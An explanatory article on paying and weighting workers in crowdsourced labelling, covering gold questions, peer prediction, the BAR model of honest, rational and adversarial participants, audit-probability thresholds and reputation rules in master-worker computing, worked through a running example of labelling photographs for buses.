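# Honest, rational and adversarial workers in labelling crowds: payment incentives and robust learning

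## Labelling crowds, payments and the three kinds of worker

In crowdsourced labelling, a requester splits a large labelling job into short questions and pays many people online to answer them. Requesters use it to screen posts for abuse, mark student essays and produce training examples for machine-learning systems. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual payment on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk at a few cents a question. The totals can still be large. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent more than 25 million dollars on human preference labels for its language model Llama 2.

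A requester buys labels because she does not know the answers, so she cannot easily tell good labels from bad ones. Economists and computer scientists study how she should pay workers, and what she can still learn when some workers want her to get the wrong result.

### A job with photographs

Suppose a requester has 1,000 street photographs and wants to know which show a bus. She hires 100 workers, and each marks every photograph "bus" or "no bus". The *signal* is what a worker privately perceives when looking at a photograph. It is usually right but sometimes wrong, for instance when a tree hides most of the bus. The *report* is the label the worker submits. The two can differ, since a worker may see a bus and report "no bus", or may click without looking at all. The requester never observes the signals, so she uses a *payment rule* to calculate each worker's pay from the reports she receives.

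The simplest payment rule is a fixed sum per photograph. A careful label and a random click then earn the same, and the click is quicker. Many of the people who label data for AI systems work on platforms that pay by the task (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*). In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political discussion on Reddit, Mechanical Turk workers earned 10 cents for labelling five comments. The work had been timed at about 45 seconds, which comes to 8 dollars an hour. A worker who clicked through the five comments in nine seconds would have made 40 dollars an hour, and some workers did label without reading, or stuck to a fixed pattern of answers, to get through more of them.

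### What moves a worker

Many people do the job properly even when nobody could tell if they didn't. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) sorts workers by what they respond to.

An *honest* worker makes the effort and reports what they see, whatever the amount or form of payment. A *rational* worker chooses how hard to try and what to report so as to maximise expected payment minus the cost of the effort. The same rational worker might click at random for a flat fee and study each photograph for a well-designed bonus. Xu and colleagues cite research from Amazon in which money was the main motive of Mechanical Turk workers, so a requester there should probably expect many rational workers.

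An *adversarial* worker wants the result to be wrong, for reasons unrelated to the job. They may report anything, alone or with others, and changing the payment does not directly affect them. Schoenebeck and colleagues do not estimate how common such workers are in labelling crowds. They argue by analogy with other open systems, where designers who assumed that nobody would bother to attack have faced denial-of-service attacks and coordinated manipulation of search results.

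Papers often use these terms loosely. *Brexit Means Brexit* called its hasty workers "malicious", but they were rational in the sense just given, because at ten cents a batch, clicking fast earned them the most. The distinction matters in practice because a better payment rule may reduce haste but will not stop sabotage. However, a single wrong label looks the same whether it came from an honest mistake, haste or an attack.

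Payments do indirectly affect how much damage attackers can do, because they change how rational workers behave. Suppose the 100 workers on the bus job are 20 honest, 70 rational and 10 adversarial, so that the *adversarial share*, written α, is one tenth. Anyone who looks properly is right nine times in ten, workers err independently, and the requester takes the majority label. The ten attackers know the right answers and always report the opposite. If the payment rule gets the rational workers to look, about 81 of the 100 labels on each photograph are correct and the attack has almost no effect. If the 70 click at random instead, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 53 to 47 on average, and the majority is wrong on roughly one photograph in four. If honest workers replaced the ten attackers while the 70 still clicked at random, that error rate would drop below one in a hundred.

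### Questions with known answers

The oldest way to deter hasty work is to include questions whose answers the requester already knows, called *gold questions*. Jin and colleagues describe putting them in a quiz that workers must pass before they start, and hiding them among the ordinary questions. A platform typically discards every answer from a worker who fails, and other workers then redo those questions at extra cost. Hidden gold questions can also carry a bonus or a fine. They influence rational workers because workers can't tell which photographs are gold questions. They also expose an attacker who reverses every label, but usually miss one who lies about only a few photographs.

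Requesters pay for gold questions twice, first to establish the answers and then for workers' labels they do not need. Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call random checking very wasteful at the scale that good incentives require. An example shows why that scale has to be large. Suppose one photograph in twenty is gold, and looking at a photograph takes effort that a worker values at one cent. Looking cuts the worker's error rate from one in two to one in ten, so it avoids an average of one fine per fifty photographs. The fine must therefore exceed 50 cents, on a task that pays perhaps three cents. Xu and colleagues point out that harsh enough punishment would make even rare checks effective, but that in most real applications payments cannot fall below zero. The requester therefore has to check more often, or hold back a large bonus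 that depends on the whole batch.

A deeper limit arises with matters of opinion, where there is no answer to check against. Much current labelling is of this kind. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that when a worker says which of two chatbot replies is better, there is usually no clearly correct label. They therefore pick pairs of replies that look like all the others but on which the right choice is close to certain, and pay a bonus to workers who pass a test based on them. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, these questions were better than traditional survey checks at revealing how annotators behaved. The test helps to identify who is paying attention, but it cannot show whether an attentive worker reported their real opinion on the contested pairs, which are the ones the requester wants to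 know about.

### Paying for agreement

In *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, the requester pays each worker by comparing their reports with other workers' reports instead of with known answers. The method relies on signals about the same photograph being correlated. A worker who sees a bus has reason to think that others saw one too, and so expects the report "bus" to match. Faltings's *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* describes an early large-scale use, the ESP game. Two players who could not communicate picked keywords for the same image and scored when their words matched, and the game supplied labels for training computer vision systems.

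In the simplest version of the idea, the requester pays a worker five cents whenever their report matches that of another worker drawn at random. In this example, all 100 workers are rational, half of the photographs show a bus, and looking still takes effort worth one cent. Two workers who both look will agree on 82 photographs in 100, so each earns an average of 4.1 cents a photograph, or 3.1 after effort. A worker who always answers "bus" without looking, while everyone else still looks, matches half the time and earns 2.5 cents, so looking and telling the truth is the better choice.

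Game theorists call such a situation an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies, one for each worker, in which no rational worker can gain by changing only their own. Exact equilibrium is hard to achieve when the payment depends on a limited number of photographs and attackers wrote some of the reports. Theorists often settle for an *ε-equilibrium*, in which a worker who deviates alone can gain at most a small amount ε. If ε is a hundredth of a cent, some untruthful pattern of answers might pay slightly more than the truth, but hardly anyone would bother to look for it. Schoenebeck and colleagues require this limit on gains to hold whatever the adversarial workers do.

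Workers paid for agreement can also earn the payment without telling the truth. If all 100 workers answer "bus" every time, their reports always match, and each collects the full five cents without opening a photograph. A worker who alone starts looking at the photographs spends effort worth a cent and loses the match whenever they report "no bus". Always answering "bus" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays workers more than the truthful one but gives the requester no information. An *uninformed strategy* is any way of answering that ignores the task, such as always giving the same label or flipping a coin. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call equilibria of this sort a long-standing concern.

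The crude rule can even stop truth-telling from being an equilibrium. If only one photograph in ten shows a bus, a worker who always answers "no bus" matches a careful colleague 82 times in 100. Another careful worker would match just as often, but with more effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh fixed this for yes-or-no labels by subtracting the agreement that workers would reach anyway on unrelated tasks, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing.

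*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that repairs of this type are limited because workers can coordinate on something easy to observe. Students who grade each other's essays might grade by length and formatting, and photograph labellers might answer "bus" whenever the picture is dark. Such reports vary from one photograph to the next and match perfectly between workers, just as excellent labels would. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule that bases pay on reports alone, without advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed, can guarantee that truth-telling is the best-paid equilibrium for every worker. They recommend comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a flat sum for the rest. Xu and colleagues reply that the case against peer prediction rests on particular modelling assumptions.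 They point to earlier work in which, once workers were already trying reasonably hard, agreement payments responded to effort about as well as checks on a fifth of the tasks did.

Workers can now answer with little effort by pasting the question into a language model, and two who use the same model may agree more often than two who think about the question. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the requester collect model answers herself and give credit only for agreement beyond what those answers explain.

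Peer prediction remains appealing because it can work when there is no correct answer to check against. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Yu (2026) extends it to rankings, scoring two workers by how many pairs of items they put in the same order, and tests the rule on sushi preference data.

### Four crowds and the methods built for them

Schoenebeck and colleagues arrange the whole subject in a diagram of four cases, according to who is in the crowd.

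| Who is in the crowd | The requester's problem | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Honest workers only | Infer the true labels from well-meant but noisy reports | Statistics |
| Honest and adversarial | Infer them although attackers chose some of the reports | Robust learning |
| Rational workers only | Choose payments that make effort and truth worthwhile | Mechanism design |
| Rational and adversarial | Do both, with attackers also interfering in the payments | Both fields together |

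Majority voting belongs to the first row. Jin and colleagues say it needs a mostly reliable crowd, enough answers to each question, and answers that are independent and of similar quality. If rational workers all answer "no bus", they violate those conditions but appear to reach perfect consensus.

For the second row, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a crowd in which an unknown set of workers rates items reliably, the others may behave in any way, and a manager checks a few items in person. Such guarantees depend on how many workers are reliable. A requester who counts ten attackers in the bus job and picks a method that tolerates ten will be badly wrong if her flat fee leads the 70 rational workers to click at random, because 80 of her 100 sources are then worthless. Schoenebeck and colleagues remark that work on robust learning implicitly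 assumes that everyone except the attackers is honest, and leaves open how the requester obtained the good data.

The opposite omission is common in the third row. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, reward workers who side with the majority and penalise those who do not. Their model explicitly excludes collusion and "Byzantine" behaviour, the computer-science term for arbitrary misconduct. Attackers matter under any such rule because their reports affect other workers' pay. In the earlier example of the five-cent matching rule, suppose half of the photographs show a bus and ten attackers report the opposite of what they see. If the other workers all look, looking is worth about 2.8 cents a photograph, still more than the 2.5 cents for always answering "bus". With thirty attackers it is worth about 2.1 cents, so the other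 seventy workers, if rational, do better to stop looking, and the requester gets no useful labels from them either.

Schoenebeck and colleagues believe their work is the first on paying for information in the fourth case. They leave honest workers out of the model and treat everyone who is not an attacker as rational. This is the more demanding assumption, since under a rule that pays most for the truth, a rational worker gives the same report that an honest worker would give without pay.

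## Formal models of a mixed crowd

Computer scientists divided participants into honest, rational and adversarial long before anyone applied the idea to paid labelling. The division comes from the study of computer networks whose machines belong to many owners, with nobody in overall charge. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built one such network, a backup service whose members store copies of each other's files. A member benefits when others store her files but gives up disk space to store theirs, so she has a reason to leave the storing to them.

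### Where the three types come from

Engineers already had methods for handling misbehaving machines, but these treated every departure from the rules as a fault and worked only while the number of faults stayed below a fixed limit. Such a limit is not credible when every participant can gain by cheating. Models that assume everyone is selfish account for cheating, but they can fail if even one machine is broken.

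Aiyer and colleagues combined the two approaches in the *BAR model*, named after its Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants. An altruistic participant, like the honest worker in a labelling crowd, follows the rules even when breaking them would benefit them. A rational one breaks the rules only when that increases their net benefit, which the designer knows how to calculate. A Byzantine participant may do anything for any reason, so this group includes misconfigured machines as well as attackers. By the same definition, a labeller who misread the instructions and swapped "bus" with "no bus" counts as adversarial, and the requester doesn't need to find out whether the swap was deliberate.

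The BAR model allows a stricter and a looser guarantee. The stricter one is that the system works and every rational participant does best by following the rules exactly. The looser one is only that the system works, whatever rational participants do in their own interest. A requester who wanted only the looser guarantee would accept workers taking short cuts on easy photographs, as long as the final labels were correct.

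Aiyer and colleagues assumed that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine, which allows 32 in a group of 100. They counted colluding participants as Byzantine too. They also assumed that rational participants are cautious and expect the largest permitted number of Byzantine participants, acting in whatever way hurts the rational participants most. A trusted authority controlled who could join, so nobody could enter under several names. This condition is harder to meet in a labelling marketplace, where workers are often anonymous and stay only briefly, and where an attacker who opens ten accounts has the influence of ten workers.

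*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) applies the model to blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central operator. Some blockchain participants have broken the rules to increase their rewards.

### Coalitions and arbitrary players

An ordinary equilibrium only rules out gains by one person acting alone. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) extended the idea to groups. A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can change its behaviour so that even one member does better. The definition does not require every member to gain, because one person may control the others or pay them to go along. A set of strategies is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can make anybody else worse off, whatever the group does.

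In a *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating from the recommended strategies, whatever up to t other players do. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0.

Abraham and colleagues describe the t players as having "unexpected" preferences, which need not be hostile. Their example is Gnutella, a file-sharing network where almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Because sharing brought users no benefit and some legal risk, a designer who assumed that everyone was selfish would have predicted no sharing.

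The five-cent matching rule from the bus job fails both tests. Ten attackers who reverse their reports cut everyone else's earnings from 3.1 to 2.8 cents a photograph, so the rule is not 10-immune. It is not 2-resilient either, because two friends can gain by agreeing that one of them will look at each photograph and both will submit her answer. The requester then counts one opinion twice. The friends always match each other, which raises their average payment slightly, to 4.11 cents. The friend who looks gains about a hundredth of a cent, and the other also saves the effort, worth a full cent.

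Azouvi and Hicks's (2019) survey of game theory for cryptocurrencies, *SoK*, cites a proof that no protocol is (k,t)-robust if any participant may crash and communication is both necessary and costly. Most later designers have therefore settled for approximate guarantees or limited what coalitions can do.

### The price of malice

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, asked how much harm malicious players do to a system whose other members are selfish. They started from an existing measure, the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost to participants in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Their own measure, the *price of malice*, is the factor by which a given number of malicious players multiplies the price of anarchy.

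Their example is a network in which each computer's owner decides whether to install anti-virus software. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected neighbour. A malicious owner who leaves a computer unprotected can open a path for the virus, which raises the price of malice above one.

The price can also fall below one. If owners know that some of their neighbours will not protect themselves, they can no longer rely on others to stop the virus, so more of them install the software. Moscibroda and colleagues found this improvement when selfish players were highly risk-averse. Azouvi and Hicks describe it as a "fear factor". The effect depends on the selfish players knowing that the malicious ones exist.

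A requester cares more about wrong labels than about workers' costs, but she can make a similar comparison. In the bus crowd of 20 honest, 70 rational and 10 adversarial workers, the adversaries multiply the majority's errors by more than 25 when the rational workers click at random, but add almost none when the rational workers look properly.

### Three models closer to labelling

In *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Internet-based Master-Worker Computing with Untrusted and Selfish Workers*, Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro study a "master" who sends the same calculation to several workers over the internet, as the volunteer project SETI@home does. The master either accepts the majority answer or audits the workers by doing the calculation herself.

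Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, study people paid to check computations recorded on a blockchain. Each verifier privately observes whether a computation looks valid and submits a report, much as a labeller does for one photograph. If nobody ever submits a false computation, a verifier who reports "valid" without checking is always right. The system therefore plants marked items for verifiers to find, which serve the same purpose as gold questions. Zhao and colleagues model four types of verifier because they separate colluding workers, who maximise their group's total pay, from malicious ones, who may do anything.

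In Schoenebeck and colleagues' model of labelling, n workers all answer the same m questions, and a single adversary controls αn of the workers.

| | Master–worker model | Verification model | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer knows about the mix | The probability of each type, but not who belongs to it | An upper limit on colluding and malicious workers combined | An upper limit on the adversarial share |
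| What the attackers know | Enough to give a wrong answer every time | Nothing that other workers observe or report | Every signal of the workers under the adversary's control |
| Collusion | Everyone who cheats gives the same wrong answer | Groups may maximise joint pay, but members do not pool what they observe | Attackers coordinate fully; rational workers do not share signals |
| Guarantee | The accepted answer is wrong with at most a chosen probability | Honest checking is the best strategy for each worker, if the other non-malicious workers are honest | Truth-telling is an ε-equilibrium, with nearly the highest pay |

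The models provide different kinds of guarantees. Fernández Anta and colleagues limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer, which is what a requester ultimately wants. Zhao and colleagues guarantee only that workers have good reason to be honest, and leave how to combine their reports to future work. Schoenebeck and colleagues also define their guarantee in terms of payments, but their robust learning methods can help produce the final labels.

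They also differ in how much the designer must know about the task. Zhao and colleagues' verifiers report on a single item, so the designer needs a good advance estimate of how often each observation occurs and how often verifiers make mistakes. In Schoenebeck and colleagues' setting there are many similar questions, so the designer can estimate these patterns from the reports.

### The same crowd in each model

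Take the 20 honest, 70 rational and 10 adversarial workers again. In the master–worker model, the requester knows these proportions and treats them as probabilities. Suppose she sends each photograph to nine workers. The chance that any one reply is wrong is q = α + ρc, where α is the adversarial share, ρ is the rational share and c is the probability that a rational worker cheats. If she audits with probability p, the chance that she accepts a wrong label is

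(1 − p) × the probability that at least five of the nine replies are wrong.

If payments lead the rational workers to do the job, then c = 0 and q = 0.1, and the majority is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 photographs, even without audits. If the rational workers all cheat, q rises to 0.8 and the majority is wrong on 98 per cent of photographs. To reduce the error rate to 1 per cent, the requester would have to audit about 99 per cent of the photographs, so hiring workers would save little effort.

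This calculation overstates the harm done by lazy labellers, because Fernández Anta and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which every cheat gives the same wrong answer. Labellers who click at random on a yes-or-no question are right half the time, which would lower q to 0.45 and the majority's error rate to 38 per cent. The model also overstates the accuracy of honest workers by assuming that their answers are always correct. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for a photograph in which a tree hides the bus.

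*Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to many rounds with the same workers and uses reputation to deal with the malicious ones. The goal is to reach a state after which the master always gets correct answers. The model assumes that malicious workers are always wrong, so it leaves out an attacker who earns a good reputation with correct answers and then starts to lie.

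In the verification model, the requester no longer needs the exact proportions, only confidence that colluding and malicious workers together stay below a limit set by her payment rule. The rule's safety margin is the minimum that an honest worker expects to gain after effort, and that anyone else expects to lose. For a limit of ten in 100, this margin must be at least about a fifth of the largest reward or fine for a single comparison. If five of the 70 rational workers collude, the number that counts towards the limit rises from ten to 15.

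Zhao and colleagues show that, below the limit, such a group also maximises its total pay by being honest, provided each member judges only from their own observation. The two friends who share one answer break this condition, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that colluders who pool their observations have an incentive to report the same thing. Such a group may profit, but while it is small it does not spoil the other workers' incentives.

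The labelling model has the most capable attackers. If each of the ten attackers receives a correct signal nine times in ten, the adversary can pool their signals and learn the right answer on about 999 photographs in 1,000. It can then have all ten submit wrong labels on almost any photograph, while attackers who each reversed their own signal would submit about nine. The adversary also sees its workers' signals on all 1,000 photographs before choosing any report, so it can answer correctly on 990 and attack the other ten. It does not see the other 90 workers' signals or reports.

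Rational workers have far less freedom in this model. Each chooses one rule for turning a signal into a report, such as "report what I see" or "always answer 'bus'", and applies it to every photograph separately. This excludes workers who look carefully at the first 200 photographs and click through the rest, as a tired worker might well do.

Schoenebeck and colleagues call a payment rule *ε-informed truthful* if it meets three conditions, whatever the adversary does:

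- Truth-telling is an ε-equilibrium.
- No combination of rational workers' strategies pays any of them more than ε above what truth-telling pays.
- Truth-telling pays strictly more than any combination of uninformed strategies.

The pay requirement is demanding because the adversary may behave differently in the two cases compared. Truth-telling under the most damaging attack must pay nearly as much as any other behaviour under the most helpful attack. The result is close to an approximate form of (k,t)-robustness, in which t is the number of attackers and the rational workers may coordinate their strategies but not share their signals. For labels with no true answer, however, Schoenebeck and colleagues prove their main result only when all rational workers use the same strategy.

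The proofs for these stronger conditions allow a much smaller adversarial share, because they rely on a learning algorithm that tolerates at most one bad source in 900. Even a single attacker among 100 workers is too many. A better algorithm would raise the limit directly. For now, the proofs do not cover the bus crowd, though the other two models can handle ten attackers under suitable payments.

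### Leaving honest workers out

The labelling model groups the 20 honest workers with the 70 rational ones. Aiyer and colleagues made a similar choice in 2005, when they defined altruistic participants but designed protocols that did not depend on having any. This is cautious, since a requester can rarely tell how many honest workers she has.

The omission limits what anyone can prove. If nobody else looks at the photographs, a worker who starts looking learns nothing that helps to predict the other reports. A rule that only compares reports with each other therefore cannot reward the effort, so some uninformed equilibrium always remains. An ε-informed truthful rule makes that equilibrium less profitable than truthful reporting but does not remove it.

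Schoenebeck and colleagues believe that stronger guarantees are possible, either by assuming that some workers are honest or by using different payment rules from earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu. They also hope to detect and punish attackers. Only the first of these three approaches would put honest workers back into the model.

The bus job suggests how honest workers could help. Suppose the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays for agreement beyond chance, and all but one of the 70 rational workers always answer "bus". If the last one looks, her reports would agree with the 20 honest workers' reports 32 percentage points more often than chance. They would agree with the ten attackers' reports 32 points less often than chance, if each attacker reverses what they see. Averaged over all 99 other workers, her agreement would be about 3.2 points above chance.

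That is enough to justify a cent's worth of effort if the payment scale is at least 31 cents for full agreement. At that scale, always answering "bus" is no longer an equilibrium. Once all the rational workers looked at the photographs, the requester would pay each of them about eight cents a photograph, which is expensive for this kind of work. But without the honest workers, no scale would be large enough.

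### Hybrid crowds

A crowd can also include people with different kinds of information, a case that Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021) study in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*. In their example, a forecaster asks whether it will be sunny tomorrow. Experts can give a probability, while others can say only whether sun or rain is more likely. The forecaster does not know who is an expert or how many experts there are.

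Asking everyone for a probability would confuse the non-experts, but yes-or-no answers would leave out part of what the experts know. If people choose which to give, a non-expert may invent a probability because it pays more. Han and colleagues design payments so that nobody can expect to earn more by misreporting. A misreport has the same expected payment as a truthful report only if it implies the same probability of sun.

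"Expert" here refers to how detailed a person's information is, not to its accuracy or the person's motives. Han and colleagues remark that a bad doctor may be less accurate than a good non-expert. They assume that everyone is strategic and that nobody is adversarial, so their model doesn't cover an expert who wants the forecast to be wrong.

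## Auditing answers and weighting workers by reputation

If a task has one correct answer, a requester can always find it by doing the work herself. She hires workers because doing every task herself would be too expensive, so she needs to know the fewest answers she must check. Fernández Anta and colleagues worked this out for a single round of work, and Christoforou and colleagues for a long series of rounds with the same workers. In both models, she either audits a task by doing it herself or accepts the answer that wins the workers' vote.

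A worker either does the task and returns the correct answer, or cheats by returning a wrong one without doing the work. The papers' "malicious" workers always return a wrong answer, which makes them the simplest kind of adversarial worker. Other adversarial workers may answer correctly when that helps them.

### When cheating pays

B is the benefit a worker gets from the payment, C is the cost of doing the task, P is the fine for cheating and p is the probability of an audit. If the requester audits, she pays every worker who was right and fines every worker who cheated. If she doesn't, she pays only the workers whose answer won the vote and fines nobody.

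| | Worker does the task | Worker cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | B − C | −P |
| No audit, correct answer wins | B − C | 0 |
| No audit, wrong answer wins | −C | B |

Suppose a rational worker expects the correct answer to win and knows that their own reply cannot change the outcome. Doing the task earns B − C whether or not the requester audits, while cheating earns −pP on average. Doing the task is therefore at least as good as cheating whenever B ≥ C, even if the requester never audits.

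If the worker expects the wrong answer to win, doing the task brings in the payment only when there is an audit, so it is worth pB − C on average. Cheating is worth (1 − p)B − pP. Doing the task is at least as good when

p ≥ (B + C) / (2B + P).

With B = 1 and C = 0.1, the requester must audit with a probability of about 0.37 if the fine equals the payment (P = 1), and 0.10 if the fine is nine times as large. If she cannot fine anyone, the probability must be 0.55.

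This threshold follows from the payoffs and is not one of the papers' theorems. Fernández Anta and colleagues prove a more general result for workers who know only how common each type is, and so cannot be sure which side will win. Their formula gives the same threshold when a wrong majority is certain. For nine workers drawn from the bus crowd, which is 10 per cent malicious and 70 per cent rational, it gives audit probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.09 for the same two fines. At those rates the rational workers do the task, so the requester avoids the near-constant audits she would need if they all cheated.

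Fernández Anta and colleagues also consider other ways of paying when there is no audit. The same comparison of payoffs gives a threshold for each, again with B = 1, C = 0.1 and a wrong answer that is certain to win:

| Payment without an audit | Audit probability needed | No fine | P = 1 | P = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the majority | (B + C) / (2B + P) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Pay the majority, fine the minority | 1/2 + C / (2B + 2P) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
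| Pay everyone, or nobody | C / (B + P) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Paying the majority does badly here because it rewards workers for joining the cheats. Raising a fine on the minority barely helps, because the fine falls on workers who were right but were outvoted. Paying everyone removes any reason to side with the majority, so the only motive left for cheating is the saved effort, but the requester then pays all the cheats she does not catch. Paying nobody is cheaper, but a worker who does the task then earns only pB − C on average. Rational workers would turn the job down unless p were above 0.10, however large the fine.

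Fernández Anta and colleagues prove that the requester has only two ways to guarantee a low error rate. She can make honesty the only equilibrium, or she can audit so often that the guarantee holds even if every rational worker cheats. No other approach works because whenever some equilibrium involves cheating, there is also one in which all the rational workers cheat, and she cannot rule out that they will settle on it. In the researchers' mechanism, she sends the audit probability and the payoffs with each task so that workers can check that cheating is not profitable.

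Rational workers might also cheat in groups. In *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Crowdsourcing Computation under Collusion*, Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues (2015) simulated several forms of collusion. Over a wide range of realistic payoffs, both the requester and the workers did better in the equilibrium where nobody cheats.

### Giving malicious workers less weight

None of these thresholds applies to malicious workers. If five workers in a group of nine are malicious, the majority answer is always wrong and only an audit can correct it. A fine of 900 deters them no more than a fine of nine. The requester would have to audit 99 per cent of tasks to reduce the error rate to 1 per cent. The other four workers would also lose pay, because she would pay them only when she audited.

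Christoforou and colleagues therefore have the requester keep a *reputation* for each worker, based on the audits so far, and accept the answer whose supporters have the higher total reputation. This limits the damage that malicious workers do to the result and restores rational workers' incentive to be honest. Once reliable workers hold most of the reputation, the correct answer wins, and B ≥ C is enough to make honesty worthwhile.

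Under the *linear* rule, a worker's reputation is the number of audits they have passed plus one, divided by the total number of audits plus two. Under the *exponential* rule, it is a fixed base between 0 and 1 raised to the power of the number of audits the worker has failed. Reputation never rises under this rule, and with a base of 0.5, each failure halves it.

Suppose one reliable worker faces nine malicious ones. After k audits, the linear rule gives the reliable worker a reputation of (k + 1)/(k + 2) and the malicious workers a total of 9/(k + 2). The reliable worker outweighs them once k + 1 is greater than nine, which takes nine audits. Under the exponential rule with base 0.5, the reliable worker's reputation is 1 and the malicious workers' total is 9 × 0.5ᵏ. That total is 1.13 after three audits and 0.56 after four, so four audits are enough.

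The gap widens in larger groups. Against 99 malicious workers, the linear rule needs 99 audits, while the exponential rule needs seven. Christoforou and colleagues also tested a rule adapted from BOINC, the software that runs SETI@home. It gives workers no weight until they have passed ten audits in a row, so a reliable worker needs ten audits regardless of how many workers are malicious.

### Learning over many rounds

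The rational workers in this model learn by trial and error rather than by calculating thresholds. After each round, they compare their earnings with an *aspiration*, the least they hope to earn in a round. If what they did, whether cheating or doing the task, earned more than that, they become more likely to do it again, and if it earned less, they become less likely to.

In the simulations, B is 1, C is 0.1, the aspiration is 0.1 and there is no fine. A cheat on the winning side of the vote earns 1 and becomes nine percentage points more likely to cheat in the next round. A worker who does the task and gets paid nets 0.9 and becomes eight points less likely to cheat. A cheat who earns nothing becomes only one point less likely to cheat again, while a worker who does the task but is outvoted loses 0.1 and becomes two points more likely to cheat.

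The requester also adjusts the audit probability after each audit. She raises it if the workers she has just caught hold more than half of the group's total reputation, and lowers it if they hold less. Each change is at most five percentage points, and the probability never falls below a fixed minimum of 1 per cent. The workers do not know that she keeps reputations, and their reputations do not affect their pay.

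She is aiming for what Christoforou and colleagues call *eventual correctness*. From some round onwards, she must receive the right answer every time while auditing only at the minimum rate. They prove that she will get there under these conditions:

- The minimum audit rate is above zero. Without audits, cheats who start with most of the weight keep winning the vote and collecting the payment, and rational workers may learn to join them.
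- The payment covers each rational worker's cost and aspiration.
- At least one worker is not malicious.
- A long enough run of audits always puts reliable workers ahead of malicious ones, and a group that is ahead stays ahead when everyone passes an audit.

The exponential rule meets the last condition, because passing an audit changes nobody's reputation, but the linear rule does not. Suppose one worker has passed all nine of their audits, and four others have each passed only one of their nine. The first worker has a reputation of 10/11, and the other four have a combined reputation of 8/11. If all five pass the next audit, the first worker's reputation rises to 11/12 and the combined reputation of the four rises to 12/12. Although each of the four has failed eight audits out of ten, together they now outvote the worker with the perfect record.

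The theorem does not specify how long the requester must wait. *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (2015) treats the problem as a repeated game and instead limits the chance of a wrong answer in each round to a level she chooses.

### Simulated crowds

Christoforou and colleagues simulated groups of nine workers, usually averaging the results of ten runs. When all nine were rational and began by cheating half the time, the audit probability fell from 0.5 to the minimum in roughly 100 rounds under every rule. It fell slightly sooner without reputations, so a requester who is sure all her workers are rational doesn't need reputations. When the workers began by cheating every time, most versions took 120 to 150 rounds to reach the minimum.

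The next simulations mixed malicious workers with rational ones who began by cheating every time. Without reputations, the requester took a long time to reach the minimum audit rate with five rational and four malicious workers, and she ended up auditing every round with four rational and five malicious, or one and eight. With reputations, she reached the minimum rate in all three crowds. Each additional malicious worker increased the time this took under the linear rule, but their number did not affect the time under the exponential rule.

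The exponential rule also did best when the requester tried to save on wages. In one simulation with nine rational workers, she paid just one of them enough to cover cost and aspiration. Only the exponential rule reached eventual correctness within 2,000 rounds. Under that rule, the well-paid worker came to outweigh the other eight combined, so their cheating no longer affected the result.

In another simulation, five of nine rational workers turned malicious at round 500, after the group's behaviour had stabilised. Correct answers resumed within a few hundred rounds, but sooner under the linear rule than the exponential one. Under the exponential rule, the remaining workers could not regain the reputation they had lost by cheating early on, so the requester had to wait for the new attackers' reputations to fall below theirs.

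These simulations assume that all nine workers answer every time. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, cite a finding that half of BOINC's workers are available less than 40 per cent of the time. In their model, the requester picks a small group for each round from a larger pool, using each worker's record of correct answers multiplied by their record of replying. Being able to replace workers matters because a group picked at random could consist entirely of malicious workers, and no weighting could then produce a correct answer.

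They simulated groups of five drawn from pools of up to 99 workers. The exponential and BOINC rules took more rounds to settle in the larger pools, since the requester had to try out and audit many workers. The linear rule did not. With the BOINC rule, the requester accepted almost no wrong answers during the settling period, but needed at least twice as many audits as with the exponential rule. A requester who can do extra audits at the start might reasonably prefer the BOINC rule.

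### From calculations to labels

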